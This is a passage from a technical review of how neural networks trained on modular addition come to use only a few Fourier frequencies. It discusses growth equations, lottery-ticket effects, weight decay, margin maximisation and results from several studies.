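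Ding and colleagues relate these results to Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. To find a ticket, one trains the full network, removes the less important weights and returns the remaining ones to their starting values. Circles, however, have a mathematical definition, so researchers can measure all 29 before training and then look for what the surviving ones have in common. This advantage depends on knowing the possible features beforehand. In their closest experiment to training a ticket alone, Ding and colleagues also needed a complete training run to find out which frequencies to keep.

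### Embedding size as a resource

If frequencies compete for resources, more resources should let more of them survive. Ding and colleagues take the embedding dimension d as the resource.

They first checked what a random embedding already contains. A circle of frequency k requires one direction along which each embedded integer a has the value cos(2πka/p), and another along which it has the value sin(2πka/p). Each direction has d unknown coordinates and must satisfy p linear equations, one for each integer. When d is at least p, a solution exists with probability one for any frequency.

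Ding and colleagues then froze the random embedding and trained only the layers above it. As predicted, the test loss was much lower when d exceeded 59. But below that threshold, networks with at most 20 dimensions did better after 10,000 steps than those with between 20 and 59. Ding and colleagues guess that the smallest networks benefit from learning new features in their hidden layers, while the medium-sized ones learn too few features and have too few dimensions to do without them.

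At the standard size of 128 dimensions, the starting embedding contains a perfect circle for each of the 29 frequencies, so the availability of a circle cannot explain which frequencies survive. Selection must depend on how easily the rest of the network can use each circle or how fast training strengthens it.

With a trainable embedding, the number of surviving frequencies rose as d increased from 16 to 128. It also rose, on average over 100 runs, with the modulus p when d was fixed. Composite moduli showed the same trend with more variation. For these moduli, some circles put different integers at the same point. For example, modulo 12, the circle of frequency 2 puts 1 and 7 at the same point.

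Both trends fit the resource interpretation, but they have other possible explanations. A larger p brings more candidate frequencies and more training pairs. A larger d makes the starting signals more equal, because each signal is a sum over more random coordinates. Their standard deviation falls from 25 per cent of the average at d = 16 to 9 per cent at d = 128. If initial signal matters as much as the earlier experiments suggest, more equal signals could by themselves allow more frequencies to survive. One could test this by giving the starting signals the same relative spread at every d.

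### Fitting an equation to the competition

Ecologists often describe interacting species with the Lotka–Volterra equations. For prey x and predators y, these are

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y .$$

The products xy represent encounters between the two species. The equations for two features in a linear network have the same kind of structure, with products of the two features' sizes.

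Ding and colleagues tried a version with all 29 frequency signals and all their products. It fitted the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but it needs 464 coefficients for each frequency. When they used it to calculate a whole trajectory, small errors built up and the calculation quickly became unstable. They then dropped the products and fitted

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Ax+b,$$

where x lists the signals, the matrix A describes how each signal affects the growth of the others, and b is a constant. They used only the first 1,000 steps, since later data would mostly show decay.

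This simpler equation reproduced the trajectories well. It still did reasonably well when Ding and colleagues fitted it with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. They interpret the remaining positive coefficients between pairs of frequencies as cooperation and the negative ones as competition.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the ecological idea than it might seem, because a signal that merely decays also obeys a linear equation, and most of the 29 signals do little else in the end. Dropping the products also removes what makes Lotka–Volterra systems competitive, the dependence of a species' growth on its own numbers. If the solution of the linear equation converges, it converges to −A⁻¹b whatever the starting signals were, so a single fitted equation cannot express the study's main finding, that a stronger start makes survival more likely. The effect of the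 starting signals has to enter through A and b, which Ding and colleagues fit to each run after it has finished.

One suggested explanation for the linear behaviour is that wide networks can behave almost like linear models of their weights. That approximation assumes that the weights hardly move from their starting values, but in this network most of the signals fall nearly to zero.

### Results from other networks

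These results all come from one design with unusually large starting weights. Variance 1 is common for an embedding, but a hidden neuron with 256 inputs would normally start with weights about 16 times smaller. If the hidden neurons are ReLUs, the untrained network's scores are typically in the hundreds, so it starts with very confident wrong answers that training must correct. Strong weight decay may matter more with such large starting weights than with normal ones.

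Other networks also keep only a few frequencies. Neel Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight in an earlier study of one-layer transformers, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) describes six transformers trained with p = 113 from different random seeds, and the five strongest frequencies varied between them. This variation would be expected if the random starting weights select the frequencies and the task itself favours none. But a new seed changes all the starting weights at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them matter.

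In other networks, the surviving frequencies are less clearly separated from the rest. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares a transformer with two networks built from ordinary layers of neurons, all trained with p = 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5 per cent of the embedding's energy (the sum of all its signals) in the transformer, but only about 75 per cent in the other two.

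Those two networks also shared frequencies 6 and 21 among their strongest five, which the study presents as a sign of a common solution. A simpler possibility is that both runs started from the same random embedding, since both used seed 0. The initial-signal account would then predict some overlap. Two sets of five frequencies chosen at random would also share at least two about 8 per cent of the time.

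All of these counts depend on the assumption that the network uses the frequencies with large signals. Sager and colleagues tested this in trained networks with p = 31. They ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then kept or removed between 2 and 14 of them. Keeping the strongest frequencies always preserved more test accuracy than keeping random ones, and removing the strongest always did more damage. Signal is therefore a reasonable measure of use at the end of training, but the test does not show how useful a frequency was at the start.

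The most striking exception comes from He and colleagues. They trained a network of 512 neurons on the complete table for p = 23, and all 11 frequencies survived. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, which depended on its own starting weights, and with 512 neurons every frequency was practically certain to win somewhere. (Even the neuron-level result has limits. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency.)

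Ding and colleagues used fewer neurons, but that alone doesn't explain why they found so few surviving frequencies. If each of 100 neurons settled on one of 29 frequencies independently and at random, only about one frequency would be left without a neuron. For only three to five to survive, something must link the frequencies that different neurons learn. The shared trainable embedding is one candidate, because once weight decay has removed a frequency from it, no neuron can use that frequency. The two studies also differ in depth, training data and starting scale, so this explanation remains a guess until someone varies these one at a time.

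Besides the starting weights, the training data and its order may influence which frequencies survive. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) compares networks that received their training examples in different fixed orders. With a regular order, frequency 101 became the strongest in the embedding by the third pass through the data, and multiples of it such as 202 and 404 followed. With a fixed random order, frequency 2205, which was the strongest frequency in that ordering of the examples, became the strongest in the embedding by the seventh pass. Ding and colleagues drew a new data split and new hidden-layer weights for each of their 50 runs per embedding, so some of the variation that initial signal did not explain may come from the data.

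## How one frequency comes to dominate a neuron

The frequencies that Ding and colleagues counted compete in an embedding shared by all neurons, but frequencies can also compete inside a single neuron. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, yet after He and colleagues trained a network with p = 23, each of its 512 ReLU neurons had only one. They explain this by two properties of the starting weights: how strong each frequency is, and how well its wave in the input weights matches its wave in the output weights.

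### The weights of a trained neuron

After training on the complete table, each neuron's input weights and output weights both follow a cosine wave almost exactly:

$$\theta[j]=\alpha\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kj}{p}+\phi\right),\qquad \xi[j]=\beta\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kj}{p}+\psi\right).$$

Both layers have the same frequency k. The input wave has height α and phase φ, and the output wave has height β and phase ψ. He and colleagues found that the output phase was twice the input phase.

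The doubling comes from the way a neuron combines its two inputs. Suppose that it squares their sum, as in the theory that He and colleagues developed. The square contains the product of the waves for a and b, and 2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y), so the neuron's activity contains a wave in a + b. Each input contributes a phase of φ, which gives this wave a phase of 2φ. Over the whole table, the neuron raises the correct answer's score above the average score by an amount proportional to

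$$\alpha^2\beta\cos D,\qquad D=2\phi-\psi .$$

The angle D is the phase misalignment. When D = 0, the two waves match and the neuron makes the correct answer more likely by as much as its size allows. When D is more than 90°, cos D is negative and the neuron makes the correct answer less likely.

### The growth equations

When all the weights are small, the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. Reducing the loss then amounts to raising the correct answer's score above the average. On the complete table, waves of different frequencies cancel when multiplied together and summed, so each frequency in each neuron evolves independently. Gradient flow increases α²β cos D for each of them:

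$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-\left(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)p\,\sin D .$$

The main text of the paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its appendix derives the plus sign used here.

Both sizes grow at a rate proportional to cos D, so they grow faster as the misalignment D shrinks. D in turn shrinks faster when the sizes are larger. While D is above 90°, both sizes shrink, but D keeps falling, and the sizes start to grow once it drops below 90°.

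During this process, α² − 2β² and α²β sin D stay constant. If α and β start equal, sin D therefore falls roughly as 1/β³ once β has grown well beyond its starting value. This means a neuron's phases can align while its weights are still small.

### Two frequencies in one neuron

Consider two frequencies whose input and output sizes all start at the same small value κ. The first is misaligned by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and the second by 1.2 radians (about 69 degrees). At the start, the first frequency's output size grows 2.7 times as fast as the second's, because cos 0.2 is 0.98 and cos 1.2 is 0.36. The table shows how both frequencies change, with time in units of 1/(pκ) and sizes in units of κ.

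| Time | Output size, first frequency | Misalignment | Output size, second frequency | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 20.0 | 0.00 | 5.4 | 0.00 |

By time 0.4, both frequencies are nearly aligned and the first is only 28 per cent larger in magnitude. Most of its lead develops afterwards, so differences in alignment cannot explain it. The quantity α²β is a product of three factors, as in the three-layer linear network, so a frequency with a larger magnitude grows faster even relative to its size. The equations predict that the first frequency's magnitude becomes infinite at time 0.625 and the second's at 0.693. Real weights do not become infinite, and the approximation behind the equations fails once the network's scores are no longer small.

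If a frequency's misalignment D starts above a right angle, its growth is delayed, but its output size shrinks only slightly. Starting from D = 2.0, the output size falls by less than 2 per cent before D reaches a right angle. The recovery mirrors the decline, so after about 0.18 time units the frequency is back at its starting size, with a misalignment of 1.14. From then on, it grows like a frequency that started with that size and misalignment.

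The frequencies do not slow each other's growth in these equations. One becomes dominant by growing first, and something else must stop the others before they catch up. This may be the loss gradient, which shrinks once the network fits the table, as it did in the two-feature linear model. The other frequencies would then stay near their starting sizes, which are negligible only if the starting weights were small.

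### How much size matters

He et al. prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size with independent random phases, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. The frequencies keep the same ranking during training, and the probability that the result fails shrinks as p grows. The dominant frequency emerges in a time at most of the order of (log p)/(pκ), so training takes longer from smaller starting weights.

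Under these conditions, the winning frequency's lead is usually narrow. For p = 23, the 11 misalignments are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and π, so the smallest averages about 0.26 and the second smallest about 0.52. At those average values, the second-largest frequency is still 84 per cent as large as the winner after the winner has grown tenfold, and 35 per cent as large after a hundredfold growth. The paper's bound on the approximation error covers only the period in which weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size, so clear dominance may require more growth than the bound covers.

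Ordinary random weights give the frequencies in a neuron different starting sizes. The initial signals in Ding and colleagues' embedding were nearly equal because each one summed 128 random coordinates. A single neuron's input weights are only one such coordinate, so the standard deviation of the signals across frequencies is about as large as their average.

He et al. ran simulations in which they varied the starting output size and the misalignment, then compared the output sizes after 10,000 steps. Larger starting sizes and smaller misalignments both led to larger final sizes. In another simulation, they followed all the frequencies of one neuron, and the frequency that came to dominate had started with a comparatively large size and a small misalignment. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

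The growth equations also show how a frequency's starting size trades off against its alignment. Doubling both its input and output sizes makes everything happen twice as fast. In the example, the second frequency would therefore match the first if both its sizes started about 11 per cent larger. A frequency that starts at D = 2.0 would need sizes about 39 per cent larger than the first's. Random sizes often differ by more than that, so a frequency that started with larger sizes probably often beats the best-aligned one. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that a frequency's initial signal predicts whether it survives, although their frequencies competed in a shared embedding.

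### From squares to ReLUs

The growth equations describe neurons that square their inputs, but the p = 23 experiment used ReLUs. To check whether the trained weights depend on the ReLU, He and colleagues replaced it after training. The network still answered every pair correctly with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential function, but its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent with x or x³, no better than guessing among 23 answers.

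A ReLU is half the sum of x and its absolute value. When the phases of many neurons are spread evenly round the circle, the contributions from x cancel and those from the absolute value remain. The absolute value and the square are both even functions (x and −x give the same output), so the same learned weights can work with either. This supports using the square to model the finished network, but leaves open whether training selects frequencies the same way for both functions.

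Quadratic and ReLU neurons behave differently during training. He and colleagues report that networks with quadratic neurons often train unstably, because a few neurons with well-matched starting phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. The growth equations predict such differences between neurons for the same reason they predict differences between frequencies. In ReLU networks, the neurons ended up nearly equal in size.

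A ReLU neuron also does not keep its frequencies fully separate. When He and colleagues started each neuron with one frequency k, small amounts of other frequencies appeared, including 3k and 5k in the input weights. They prove that this leakage decreases with the square of the multiple, so the push towards 3k is roughly a ninth of the push towards k. The proof assumes the neuron already has a single frequency, so it explains how a ReLU neuron keeps one frequency but not how it selects one from a random mixture, which has been shown only by experiment.

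### Neurons that never settle on a frequency

Memana's August 2026 counterexample shows that when a single neuron trains alone and at least one pair activates it at the start, the probability that it ends up with one frequency can be less than one. The neuron trains on the complete table without weight decay and has separate input weights for the two numbers. The counterexample answers a question that grew out of a broader problem formulated by Lionel Levine.

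In Memana's construction, both input weights for the number 0 are ε/2, and the input weights for all other numbers are negative enough that only the pair (0, 0) activates the neuron. The output weight for the correct answer, 0, is −A, so the neuron's activity lowers that answer's score. All other output weights are 0.

Gradient flow corrects this by raising the harmful output weight and lowering the neuron's activity at the same time. If A is large enough compared with ε (more than 0.72ε when p = 23), the activity reaches zero first. No pair then activates the neuron, so all its gradients are zero and its weights stop changing.

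The frozen input weights are equal for every number except 0, and the output weights have the same shape. Such a spike contains all frequencies in equal amounts, so with p = 23 each of the 11 frequencies has one eleventh of the energy. Starting weights close to these lead to the same kind of failure, so a random Gaussian start has a positive probability of failing this way.

That probability may be extremely small. For p = 23, any start near the construction needs 44 particular input weights to be negative, and random weights do so about once in 18 trillion attempts. Neurons may also die in more common ways, but Memana does not estimate how often.

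An appendix that Memana developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol describes a second kind of failure, in which the neuron stays active on one pair and memorises it. Its weights again spread equally over all frequencies. The appendix also shows that a neuron can die after one step of ordinary gradient descent on the full table.

These results refute the claim that a lone ReLU neuron always settles on one frequency. They do not contradict the proof by He and colleagues, because a squared sum has no region where the gradient disappears. A dead neuron adds nothing to the network's scores, so every neuron that contributes to the answer could still have a single frequency. The question remains open for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that is positive everywhere. Memana's result on finite steps does not cover Adam, momentum or training on random samples.

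### Deriving the frequencies from the data

He and colleagues start by splitting the weights into Fourier waves, as earlier studies of trained networks had suggested. Wang and colleagues instead derive the waves from statistics of the training data that they call probability signatures. One such signature is the probability of each second number and answer, given the first number.

In the complete addition table, if the first number is x, the answer is the second number shifted by x places. Such a shift changes only the phase of a Fourier wave, and Fourier waves are the only basis of patterns for which this holds at every x. Wang and colleagues show that when the weights are small, these shifts determine the main part of the gradient. The equations therefore separate into one set for each frequency.

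The derivation also shows which neurons can learn the task. The part of the gradient that depends on a neuron's linear response vanishes, because every answer is equally common for each first number. The rest depends on the squared term in the neuron's response near zero. The tanh function has no such term, and networks with tanh neurons did poorly on unseen pairs. Networks with quadratic neurons could generalise well with suitable weight decay. ReLU networks also did well, but need a separate explanation because the ReLU has a corner at zero.

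Wang and colleagues tested the simplified equations on the complete table for p = 7, using 50 neurons with GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. They started the real network and the simplified system from the same weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93 per cent of those cases it was the same in both systems. With three possible frequencies, chance alone would give far less agreement. The result provides little evidence about the other half of the neurons.

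Their equations also include weight decay, which the growth equations of He and colleagues leave out. In the simplified system, each frequency follows the path it would take without decay, but on a clock that keeps slowing and never passes a limit proportional to 1/λ. A frequency grows large only if the time it would need to do so without decay is shorter than that limit.

Adding decay λ to the growth equations gives thresholds of about 1.60pκ and 1.44pκ for the two frequencies in the example, which would take 0.625 and 0.693 units of 1/(pκ), respectively. If λ lies between the thresholds, only the first frequency survives, and if λ is above both, neither does. This assumes the decay of plain gradient flow, and AdamW could produce different thresholds.

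He and colleagues also restrict their analysis to the complete table. When some pairs are missing, the effects of different frequencies on each other's growth no longer cancel exactly. Wang and colleagues prove that the disturbance from randomly missing pairs and wrong labels averages to zero, and they give an upper bound on its variance that decreases with the cube of p. But as the starting weights get smaller, part of this bound shrinks more slowly than the main gradient, so the bound cannot guarantee that the disturbance is negligible for very small weights. When He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the table, each neuron developed a main frequency with remnants of others, and weight decay later removed these remnants.

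Because the method starts from the data, it also gives predictions for other tasks. Wang and colleagues applied it to XOR, an operation that compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and writes 1 wherever the digits differ. For the numbers 0 to 63, the method predicts that cosine waves will be replaced by patterns made only of two opposite values, known as the Hadamard basis. The trained neurons that grew large each concentrated on a single Hadamard pattern. This supports the theory more strongly than finding Fourier waves again would, because those were already known from modular addition.

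### Inputs that favour some frequencies

A one-hot input contains every frequency in equal strength, so no frequency has an advantage in the data. Kunin and colleagues removed this equality by representing each integer as a cyclic shift of one fixed pattern whose frequencies differed in strength. The network had to output the pattern shifted by the sum. In an experiment with p = 20, the pattern contained three frequencies with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5.

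The network learned the three frequencies one after another, from strongest to weakest, and its loss fell in steps. The theory of alternating gradient flows divides training into two repeating phases. First, dormant neurons turn towards whatever correlates best with the remaining error while their weights are still tiny. Then some of them become active and reduce the error. After the network has learned the frequency of strength 10, the error no longer contains it, so the remaining dormant neurons turn towards the frequency of strength 5.

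The order is reliable because the pattern enters three times, once through each of the two inputs and once through the target. The initial pull on a frequency is therefore proportional to the cube of its strength, and the strongest frequency here has eight times the pull of the second. By the same scaling argument as before, the second frequency would need starting weights about eight times as large to grow equally fast. The starting weights can determine which frequency dominates when several are equally strong, but they have much less influence when one is clearly stronger in the data.

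### From addition to other groups

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from modular addition, which is one example of a group, to every finite group. A group is a set with an operation that combines two elements, has a neutral element and can always be undone. Another example is the set of all ways to reorder four objects, where the operation is to carry out one reordering after another. Unlike in modular addition, the order of the two elements matters in that group.

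A general group has irreducible representations in place of frequencies. A representation in this sense assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller independent parts. For modular addition, each matrix is a single complex number, a point on one of the circles. Other groups also need larger matrices.

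He and colleagues trained two-layer quadratic networks in two stages. In the first, they held the lengths of each neuron's three weight vectors fixed and trained only their directions, so one irreducible representation could gain strength only if others lost it. In the second, they froze the directions and trained the overall scale of each neuron. They prove that, with probability one, the first stage leaves each neuron with a single irreducible representation and its mirror image. States that mix several representations can be equilibria, but these are either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights that has probability zero.

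This result does not need equal starting sizes, unlike the earlier proof for modular addition. It still relies on the complete table, quadratic neurons and an approximate loss that is accurate when the network's scores are small. He and colleagues prove that training with the approximate loss stays close to training with the true loss for any fixed time, if the scores start small enough. However, the result that training selects a single representation concerns the limit of infinite time, which this guarantee does not cover.

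The theorem also does not identify which representation will dominate for a general group. For groups in which order does not matter, He and colleagues prove that the representation that is dominant at the start remains dominant. For other groups they rely on experiments. In the experiment with reorderings of four objects, neurons more often came to be dominated by representations with larger matrices, even though those with smaller matrices can achieve a higher value of the quantity that training increases. He and colleagues attribute this to the random starting weights, which typically contain more of the representations with larger matrices because a larger matrix has more entries.

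## How many frequencies the weight penalty favours

When each neuron learns a single frequency, the network may use many frequencies or only a few. Weight decay affects this number in two ways. Ding and colleagues observed that it removes frequencies that grow too slowly. It also penalises some correct solutions more than others. The best-known theory of this second effect predicts that a network should use every frequency. Some networks do, but others keep only a handful.

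### Why a small penalty leads to a large margin

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its scores by $c^\nu$, where ν is a fixed number. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, one-hot inputs and no biases has ν = 2, because each score is a sum of products of an input weight and an output weight. If the neurons square their inputs instead, ν = 3.

Once such a network answers every pair correctly, larger weights widen all the gaps between right and wrong answers and keep lowering the loss. To compare solutions fairly, theorists use the normalised margin, which is the smallest gap over all training examples when the weights have total size 1:

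$$\gamma(\theta)=\min_{(x,y)}\Big(f(\theta,x)[y]-\max_{y'\neq y}f(\theta,x)[y']\Big),\qquad \|\theta\|=1 .$$

Colin Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that if a network minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^r$, its normalised margin tends to the largest possible value as λ tends to zero. A network with normalised margin γ and weights of size R has a loss of roughly $e^{-\gamma R^\nu}$. To reach a given low loss, $R^\nu$ has to be proportional to 1/γ, so the solution with the largest margin needs the smallest weights.

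The theorem holds for any norm and any positive power r if the network is homogeneous and can classify every example correctly. However, it describes only the global minimum of the penalised loss as the penalty's strength approaches zero, and training may not find that minimum.

Also in 2019, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved a related result for training without a penalty. According to the summary in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), once the loss of a homogeneous network is low enough, the direction of its weights tends to a KKT point of the margin problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, but it may be only a local maximum or not a maximum. Here, the size of the weights is their Euclidean norm. Neither theorem directly covers AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

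### The gap at p = 59

Suppose a network's scores are pure cosine waves with a total amplitude of 1. With a single frequency k, the correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer that is off by d scores cos(2πkd/59). Because 59 is prime, some d makes kd leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. The highest-scoring wrong answer therefore scores cos(2π/59), and the gap between it and the correct answer is 1 − cos(2π/59), or about 0.0057, whichever k the network uses.

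With three frequencies that each have a third of the amplitude, the gap becomes

$$1-\max_{d\neq 0}\ \tfrac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k_i d}{59}\right).$$

With frequencies 1, 4 and 16, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 15. Multiplying 15 by each frequency and dividing by the modulus leaves remainders of 15, 1 and 4, so this answer scores (−0.03 + 0.99 + 0.91)/3, or 0.63. That is 0.37 below the correct answer's score, a gap about 66 times as large as with one frequency.

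The choice of frequencies matters as much as their number. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, an answer that is off by one lies close to the correct answer on all three circles, so the gap is only 0.026. With all 29 frequencies, every wrong answer scores −1/58 and the gap is 1.02. To produce a gap of 10 with one frequency, a network would need a total amplitude of about 1,765. It would need about 27 with frequencies 1, 4 and 16, and about 10 with all 29.

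These figures compare solutions of equal amplitude, but weight decay acts on the weights. Whether it favours 29 frequencies over three depends on how much weight a network needs to produce a given amplitude.

### A proof that every frequency is needed

Morwani and colleagues answered this question exactly for one kind of network. It has one hidden layer of squaring neurons, one-hot inputs and no biases. Each neuron has separate input weights u and v for the two numbers and output weights w, and contributes $(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_c$ to the score of answer c. They measured the size of the weights with the $L_{2,3}$ norm, which takes the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root:

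$$\|\theta\|_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\|u_i\|^2+\|v_i\|^2+\|w_i\|^2\big)^{3/2}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Their theorem covers the complete addition table for a prime p > 2 and a network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The largest possible margin is

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)} .$$

In any network that reaches it, each neuron's three weight vectors are cosine waves of the same frequency and height, and the two input phases add up to the output phase. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

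The proof starts from an easier quantity. For each pair of inputs, Morwani and colleagues compare the correct answer with the average wrong answer instead of the best one, and they average over all pairs instead of taking the worst. Both changes can only raise the value, so the best possible average is an upper bound on the best margin. An average is also a sum over neurons, which means that each neuron can be optimised separately. One neuron contributes

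$$\frac{4}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{k}U_kV_kW_k\cos D_k,$$

where the sum runs over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. $U_k$, $V_k$ and $W_k$ are the sizes of the Fourier coefficients of u, v and w at frequency k, and $D_k$ is the phase misalignment, here the sum of the two input phases minus the output phase.

The cosine is largest when the phases match. The best neuron then has only one frequency, because each frequency contributes a product of three sizes. If the neuron divided its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each product would be 0.35 of the single-frequency value, and the two together would give only 0.71 of it.

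A network made of such neurons reaches the upper bound only if all pairs have the same gap and all wrong answers tie. If the neurons share one frequency, the wrong answers do not tie, because some are closer than others to the right answer on the circle. With every frequency at equal strength, the waves cancel at every wrong answer. Morwani and colleagues build this network from eight neurons per frequency, which gives the minimum of 4(p − 1) neurons. The network needs neurons at every frequency, because a score that is high at the right answer and equal everywhere else contains all the frequencies, and each neuron can supply only one.

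The same kind of network could also memorise the table, using two neurons for each pair, or 6,962 neurons at p = 59. Those neurons contain all frequencies equally. Even with the best balance between input and output weights, this network's margin at p = 59 is about 5.5 times smaller than the maximum.

To test the theorem, Morwani and colleagues trained 500 neurons on the complete table for p = 71, using gradient descent with a small $L_{2,3}$ penalty. The margin approached the predicted maximum, and nearly all the energy of each neuron's input weights lay at a single frequency. They also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary squared penalty, and there the strongest frequency held about 90 per cent of a neuron's energy. In both networks, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies.

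### Why the norm matters

Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, whereas the $L_{2,3}$ norm sums the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Morwani and colleagues chose the cube because it matches how the network's output scales with its weights. If N squaring neurons share an amplitude A equally, the cube of each neuron's length is proportional to A/N. The sum of the cubes is then proportional to A regardless of N, so adding frequencies does not increase it. The sum of squares is proportional to $A^{2/3}N^{1/3}$, so doubling the number of neurons raises it by 26 per cent.

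For squaring neurons, the number of frequencies the weight penalty favours could depend on the choice of norm. The theorem does not show that ordinary weight decay favours every frequency, and the added penalty for using more neurons favours fewer frequencies. Morwani and colleagues did not report an experiment that combined squaring neurons with ordinary weight decay.

For ReLU neurons with one-hot inputs, the output scales with the square of a neuron's length, so splitting the same output among more neurons doesn't change the ordinary penalty. In a footnote, Edelman and colleagues call $L_{2,3}$ the natural norm for squaring neurons in the same sense that the ordinary norm is natural for ReLUs. The near-even spread of frequencies in the ReLU experiment fits this, although the theorem does not cover ReLUs.

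### What the loss rewards early in training

The margin theorems describe the end of training. He and colleagues connect them to its beginning. While small starting weights keep the scores $f_j$ close to zero, the loss on one pair with correct answer y is approximately

$$-f_y+\log\sum_{j}e^{f_j}\;\approx\;\log p-\Big(f_y-\frac1p\sum_j f_j\Big).$$

Gradient flow increased the bracket, or average margin, in the growth equations for a single neuron. This is almost the same quantity that Morwani and colleagues optimise for each neuron, which explains why neurons start to concentrate on one frequency before the network predicts better than chance.

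Using more frequencies doesn't increase the average margin, though. At a total amplitude of 1, the average margin is the same for one frequency as for 29. More frequencies help only when the closest wrong answer matters more than the average one, which happens once the scores have grown.

A network could thus contain every frequency even if the margin had no influence on which frequencies were selected. If each of 500 neurons were assigned one of 35 frequencies independently and at random, the chance of any frequency being missing would be below one in 50,000. The same holds for the network with p = 23. In their study of group composition, He and colleagues also found neurons spread evenly over the frequencies, even though they held the lengths of the weight vectors fixed while the frequencies were competing. Finding every frequency is therefore weak evidence for margin maximisation. The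 measured margin is stronger evidence, because reaching the maximum requires the frequencies to be balanced as well as present.

He and colleagues also compared constructed networks with the same number of neurons but different sets of frequencies and phases. The largest gap came from using all frequencies with evenly spread phases. However, their networks use the same input weights for both numbers, which leaves an imperfection that the network in the theorem avoids. With squaring neurons and inputs a and b, the scores of the wrong answers 2a and 2b rise half as far above the rest as the right answer's score.

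### How many frequencies are enough

Most of the benefit comes from the first few frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by Gavin McCracken and colleagues, estimates how many a network needs if it chooses them at random and gives them equal amplitude. For a modulus n, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if the number of frequencies m satisfies

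$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

The required number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of n. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, the condition reduces to m > ln n, so both n = 59 and n = 113 need at least five frequencies. This is close to the number that trained transformers use.

But the agreement depends on the constants. Requiring ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5 at n = 59 raises the number to 14, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which values describe real networks. Their derivation is also approximate, because it replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which overstates the gap, and estimates a probability from the volume of a region. The formula is better read as an estimate of how the number grows than as a guarantee.

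McCracken and colleagues then counted frequencies in transformers and simpler networks with trainable embeddings. The simpler networks covered moduli from 3 to 4,999, and the counts grew with the modulus, closely following logarithmic curves. But the training settings also changed with the modulus. In the simpler networks, weight decay fell from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest. Weaker decay leaves more frequencies in Ding and colleagues' network, so part of this growth may come from the settings.

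The estimate shows that a few frequencies can be enough, but it doesn't explain why a network would use only a few. Adding the remaining frequencies at equal amplitude would still increase the margin.

### Why some networks keep only a few

The experiments divide according to the design of the network.

| Experiment | Modulus | Inputs and hidden layers | Frequencies in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | 71 | One-hot, one layer of 500 neurons | All 35 |
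| He and colleagues | 23 | One-hot, one layer of 512 | All 11 |
| McCracken and colleagues | 59 to 66 | One-hot, one layer of 1,024 | About half the modulus, which is all of them |
| McCracken and colleagues | 59 to 66 | Trainable embedding, one layer of 1,024 | Far fewer |
| Ding and colleagues | 59 | Trainable embedding, two layers of 100 | Usually 3 to 5 of 29 |
| Nanda and colleagues | 113 | Transformer with trainable embedding | 3 to 8 of 56 |

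Some of the spread may come from how researchers count. At p = 31, Sager and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam needed an average of 6.7 of their 15 frequencies, taken strongest first, to recover 95 per cent of their test accuracy. Networks trained with DFC, a different learning rule, needed 9.3. A network can contain more frequencies than it needs for accuracy, so these counts are not directly comparable with those in the table. The difference between using a handful of frequencies and using all of them is too large for counting methods alone to explain.

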